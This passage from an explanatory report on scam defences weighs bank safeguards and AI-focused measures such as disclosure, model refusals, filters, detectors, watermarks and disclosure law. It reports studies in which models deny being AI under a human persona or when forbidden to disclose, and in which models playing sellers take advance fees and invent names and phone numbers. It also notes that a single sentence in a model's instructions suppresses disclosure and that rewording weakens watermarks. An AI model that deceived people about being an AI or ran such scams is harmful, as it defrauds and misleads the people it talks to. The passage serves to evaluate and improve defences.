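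| 4. Bank warnings, holds and branch staff | Banks' and police counts of losses prevented | Unknown false alarms and later payments |
| 5. Duties on platforms | Fewer cases on Singapore's designated services | Other scams fell as fast |
| 6. Police restriction orders | 12 orders, one lifted as no longer needed | Far too few to judge |
| 7. Call-backs, second approvals, code words | Expert advice and reasoning | How often people use them in time |
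| 8. Email authentication, dating-app checks | How they work | Fraud figures don't isolate their effect |

An individual should probably rank these checks differently. The call-back ranks low mostly because a habit inside a family is harder to measure than a rule that covers every bank. It is still the best check available to Maya's aunt.

### Privacy, exclusion, cost and delay

Many of these measures require companies to watch customers more closely or share data about them. In a Singaporean trial, police gave banks the numbers and holders' details of accounts linked to scams, and for each account the banks found at least one more suspicious account that nobody had reported. This helps victims, but an innocent person could lose their account because of a mistaken match. Some safeguards need little data. With payee-name checks, the payer learns little more than whether the name matches the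 account. Face scans on dating apps are harder to defend, especially for people with good reason to hide their identity, such as someone who hasn't come out. An app could make the scan optional and label checked profiles, though scammers would then keep using unchecked ones.

Safeguards can also shut people out. Singapore's registry charges S$500 to join and S$200 a year for each sender name, which is trivial for a bank but not for a small charity. Some people in the British payments industry worry that banks will drop customers who seem risky, though Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of wider harm to the market in the first year. People under a Singaporean restriction order must ask the police for access to their own money. Ten of the 12 people under these orders did, and the police approved their requests for daily expenses. A spending limit would be less humiliating, but the banks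 said it would need major system changes, and the ministry decided not to prioritise it.

The British refund rule costs payment firms an estimated £44–56 million a year for fraud prevention, claims handling and administration, on top of the refunds themselves. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Frontier Economics also made a more cautious estimate, which adds £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international scams. This gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. All these estimates assume that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. If it would have grown by even 1 or 2%, the policy's benefits exceed its costs in every case.

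Delays to genuine payments are the hardest drawback to avoid, because fraud is such a small share of what people send, currently £116 in every £1 million. Suppose a bank's software holds 70% of scam payments and 1% of genuine ones, by value. For every £1 of fraud it stops, it delays about £123 of genuine payments. Holding payments would then be worthwhile only if delaying a genuine £1,000 payment costs the customer less than about £8. If the software wrongly held only 0.1% of genuine payments, the limit would rise to about £80, which is why banks have been trying to target their checks better. Most people would hardly notice a day's delay to a transfer between friends, but someone about to complete on a house might lose the sale. Thieves posing as solicitors often target house purchases, so a bank can't just exempt those payments. It could release the money as soon as the buyer confirms the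 account details by phoning the solicitor on a number they already had.

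## Do AI disclosure rules, model safeguards and automatic detectors help?

Some defences target the AI itself, unlike a call to Maya's own number. The AI's maker can train it to admit that it is an AI, or to refuse to run a scam. Software can scan messages for signs of fraud or machine writing, and the law can require bots to identify themselves.

### Asking the AI what it is

The easiest way to check whether you are talking to an AI is to ask. AI companies generally expect their models to answer truthfully, but in December 2025 Gressel and colleagues reported a test in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. The researchers gave the models the same instructions they had given the AI partner in their seven-day experiment, which included keeping up a human persona. They then challenged each model about being an AI in five different ways, using each one 20 times. None of the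 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

Those models are now out of date, and some newer ones disclose that they are AI much more often when they aren't told to hide it. The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* put direct questions written by real people to 17 text models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instructions about disclosure. The models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 13% of the time, and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time.

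The researchers then gave the three best text models and the three best speech models one more instruction, a sentence forbidding disclosure. Disclosure rates fell to 3–27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed almost 90% of the time when given no role, fell below 5%. A scammer would add such a sentence. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a smaller precursor to the benchmark, had found the same weakness.

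Even a respectable role can make a model much less likely to disclose that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models disclosed this in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, and in 36.2% when they had one. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon.

Disclosure on request also depends on people asking. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of participants asked directly, even though they had been told to find out whether they were talking to an AI. If a scammer's model disclosed 3–27% of the time when asked, between 1% and 8% of people like these participants would learn the truth by asking. Real targets would learn it less often, because nobody tells them to find out. Direct questions were also rarer in the dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real match. Because of the probing effect, someone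 who asks and gets a false denial may trust the partner more than before.

Developers could train models never to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, even if the operator instructs them to. But some people enjoy role-play with companion bots and may ask the question as part of the game. One solution is to let only the user, not the operator, switch disclosure off. A scammer who controls the software could still forge the user's consent, though that would take more effort than adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

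### Refusing to take part

Disclosure would be unnecessary if models refused to run scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether ten current models would play a seller who offers a free item, takes a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions never called this a scam. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Running all the conversations cost at most $18.

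The models differed widely. xAI's Grok refused all 120 times, and Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery, which removes the fraud, so counting only refusals would have made it look unsafe. The most willing model got the money in 93% of its conversations as the seller.

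These figures measure the AI sellers' willingness to take the money. They can't show how many people would pay, because the buyers were also AIs. The instructions were close to what an honest person giving away furniture might write, apart from details such as discouraging the buyer from collecting it. In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it recognised a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these. In the other 133, the seller took the money, sometimes reasoning that it intended to deliver the furniture, although it was a text program and had none.

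Buyers who wanted evidence that the seller was a person they could find paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller took part, compared with 87–92% for the other three types of buyer. Some sellers responded by inventing a name and phone number. The two models that did this most gave the wary buyer a number in 24 cases, and the buyer paid in all of them. The buyers could only chat, so they couldn't call the number.

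### Filtering messages and reading conversations

AI companies also offer filters that check what a model writes. Gressel and colleagues tested three, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues, each covering a week of contact and trust-building. None of the filters correctly detected any of the dialogues. OpenAI's flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons, such as classing a teasing remark as harassment.

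OpenAI's filter flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, but its higher rate on scam dialogues may reflect their length rather than anything specific to scams. A week's dialogue had roughly 280 turns, and a filter that wrongly flagged one turn in 1,350 would flag 18.8% of such dialogues. It might flag real couples' dialogues just as often.

Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of online shopping scams. Those scams contain threats or demands for money, whereas in romance-baiting each friendly message looks harmless by itself and the request for money comes late.

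The evidence is in the sequence of messages, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that keeps a running summary of a conversation, including who the sender claims to be and how threatening the exchange looks. It updates the summary every five messages while nothing seems wrong, and every two once the threat is high. They compared it with simpler methods on 128 scam conversations, mostly real ones that people had posted online, and 150 harmless ones:

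| What the detector read | Scams caught | Harmless chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 0% |
| The last 16 messages | 82.0% | 0% |
| The whole transcript at the end | 96.9% | 1.3% |
| A running summary | 98.4% | 2.7% |

Checking a running summary caught barely more scams than checking the whole transcript, but it can give a warning while the conversation is still going on. It also uses much less text on long chats. In a collection of romance scams with a median length of 469 turns, it needed about one twenty-third as much as rereading everything at each check.

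The detector's d' works out to about 4.1, more than twice that of the people who sorted phishing emails. But if 1% of conversations were scams, only 27% of its flags would be correct. Adnan and colleagues also wrote 76 harmless conversations that began like scams, such as a recruiter's first message or a relative asking for help. The detector flagged 6.6% of them, and at that false-alarm rate the share of correct flags would fall to 13%. It flagged wrong-number chats the most, two out of ten, and romance-baiting scams often begin that way.

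The detector also caught all 83 scams in the romance collection, half of them by the sixth turn. Little has usually happened by then, so skill alone doesn't seem to explain such early detection. Neither the collection nor the 76 look-alikes included any honest courtships, and a detector that flagged every friendly stranger on a dating site would also have caught all 83. Researchers would have to test the detector on conversations between real couples who met online to find out how useful it would be against romance scams.

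Other detectors make more mistakes. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), the best of four ready-made safety models missed 4.5% of scam conversations in one dataset, and its other scores imply that about 15% of its flags were wrong. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam phone calls, reports an average false-alarm rate of 24% for commercial models and 2% for a model the researchers trained for the task. If 1% of calls were scams, then even with every scam caught, only 4% of the commercial models' flags would be right, compared with 34% of the trained model's. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) found that large language models handled unfamiliar scams better than a smaller trained classifier, but concluded that they aren't a complete solution.

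### Warnings on phones and in messaging apps

Companies have begun to put such detectors on people's phones. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the company's messaging app warns users about scams in more than 20 countries. On the newest phones in the US, Canada and the UK, a language model on the device also checks for the gradual patterns of romance-baiting. Meta (2026) reports that Messenger warns users in some countries when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, and that they can then send recent messages to an AI for review.

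Neither company gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Google says Android blocks or warns about more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that total includes ordinary spam and doesn't measure how many scams got through. In *Use Scam Detection*, a help page about the version for phone calls, Google cautions that the feature isn't fully accurate.

Both companies limit where the warnings appear, which protects privacy and reduces false alarms. Google's call detector is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. Messenger's warning is for new contacts, so Maya's aunt wouldn't get one if a thief messaged her from Maya's account. A warning to Maya might help her aunt more. WhatsApp now alerts users to suspicious requests to link their account to another device, which is one way thieves get into accounts like Maya's.

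The effect of a single warning may not last through a long scam either. In *SCRIPTMIND*'s experiment, people who got AI help at every stage of a simulated scam call were significantly more suspicious than people who got none, but people who got only one alert were not. All of them knew beforehand that the call might be a scam, so the experiment can't show how unsuspecting people would react.

### Detecting AI writing

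Software can also try to detect machine writing, whatever the message is about. The best detector in Russell and colleagues' comparison matched their experts on whole articles, but a text message gives it far fewer words to analyze.

The same problem affects watermarks, which are hidden patterns that an AI company adds to its model's output. In one common design, the software secretly splits the vocabulary in half before each word and nudges the model towards one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. If G of the T words are favoured, the strength of the evidence, in standard deviations, is

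$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Suppose a watermarked model picks a favoured word 70% of the time. The expected z-score is then about 6.9 for a 300-word email but only 2.2 for a 30-word text message. If the detector may wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 unmarked messages, it needs to find at least 24 favoured words in the 30-word message. It would then catch about 16% of watermarked text messages and practically all of the emails. Rewording a message with another program also weakens the watermark.

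Even a perfect detector would identify only whether AI helped write a message, not whether the message was a scam. Suppose that 1% of messages are scams, and that AI helped write 80% of the scams and 20% of the honest messages. A message labeled as AI-written would then have a 3.9% chance of being a scam. If AI use in honest messages rose to 60%, that chance would fall to 1.3%, barely above the 1% for any message.

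### What disclosure laws can reach

The main disclosure law is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

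According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission says the exception for obvious cases should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This may be more useful against impersonation than the AI label, which doesn't identify who is behind a message.

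According to the European Commission, the chatbot duty applies only when the AI communicates with the person directly, not through a human intermediary. It therefore doesn't cover a scam compound worker who pastes ChatGPT's drafts into a chat, which is how the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed used AI. It would cover a fully automated scammer. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, it would also cover a bot that replies to someone on social media even once, and a chatbot that hands over to a human partway through.

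A criminal who is already breaking fraud law has little reason to obey a disclosure law. The company behind the model can't easily label the messages as AI-written either, because a scammer who rents the model builds the chat software around it and decides what the victim sees. The companies that comply are identifiable ones that a fine would hurt.

American law has the same limit. California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, bans posing as a business or a government body, whether a person or a machine wrote the message, and lets the agency seek refunds and penalties in court. As adopted, it didn't cover posing as a private person such as Maya, though stealing from her aunt is still a crime.

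Disclosure duties still help people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, a much more common problem than fraud. In *RealityTest*'s survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% had been unsure of this at some point. About nine in ten of the experiences they described were commercial, mostly with customer service. A clear label tells people in these situations what they are dealing with. Disclosure duties also give platforms a simpler reason to remove a bot, since they would need to show only that it hid being a bot, not that it cheated anyone.

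Labels could also make hidden bots more believable. Suppose 100 unfamiliar accounts consist of 69 people, 30 bots that follow the labelling rules and one scam bot that doesn't. Once the 30 bots are labelled, 69 of the 70 unlabelled accounts are human, so someone could reasonably assume that all of them are and mistake the scam bot for a person.

Article 50 has applied for only four months, so it is too early to look for an effect on fraud.

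### Account bans and downloadable models

Companies can also close scammers' accounts. Meta says it removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, removed 6.8 million such accounts in the first half of that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). These totals don't measure how much fraud the bans prevented, since a scammer can open a new account. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study said that the identities used to set up profiles cost $70–100 each. A ban is therefore a real expense for someone who sends mass messages, but a small one compared with a victim's savings. It does more harm to the scammer if it cuts off contact with a target mid-relationship, but by then the conversation has often moved to another app.

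An AI company can also ban a customer if it notices the misuse, but a ban doesn't stop anyone from running a model that can be downloaded. Six of the ten models in Squire's test have downloadable weights, and the buyer paid in 76% of all their conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed models. The gap isn't inevitable, since Muse, one of the six, often warned the buyer. But whoever runs a downloaded model can retrain it to drop the warnings or leave out the watermark, and no company sees the conversation. The most convincing imitation of a friend in *IMPersona* also came from a small open model.

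Safeguards on commercial services are still useful, because scam compounds rely on ChatGPT even though free models exist. If ChatGPT refused, some would switch, but others would lack the skill or equipment to do so. Many people who use open models rent them from a hosting company. Squire reached all ten models through hosting companies or the models' makers, so those companies could in principle have run a conversation-level detector on all of those 1,200 sales. A scam compound that ran a model on its own computers would escape that check.
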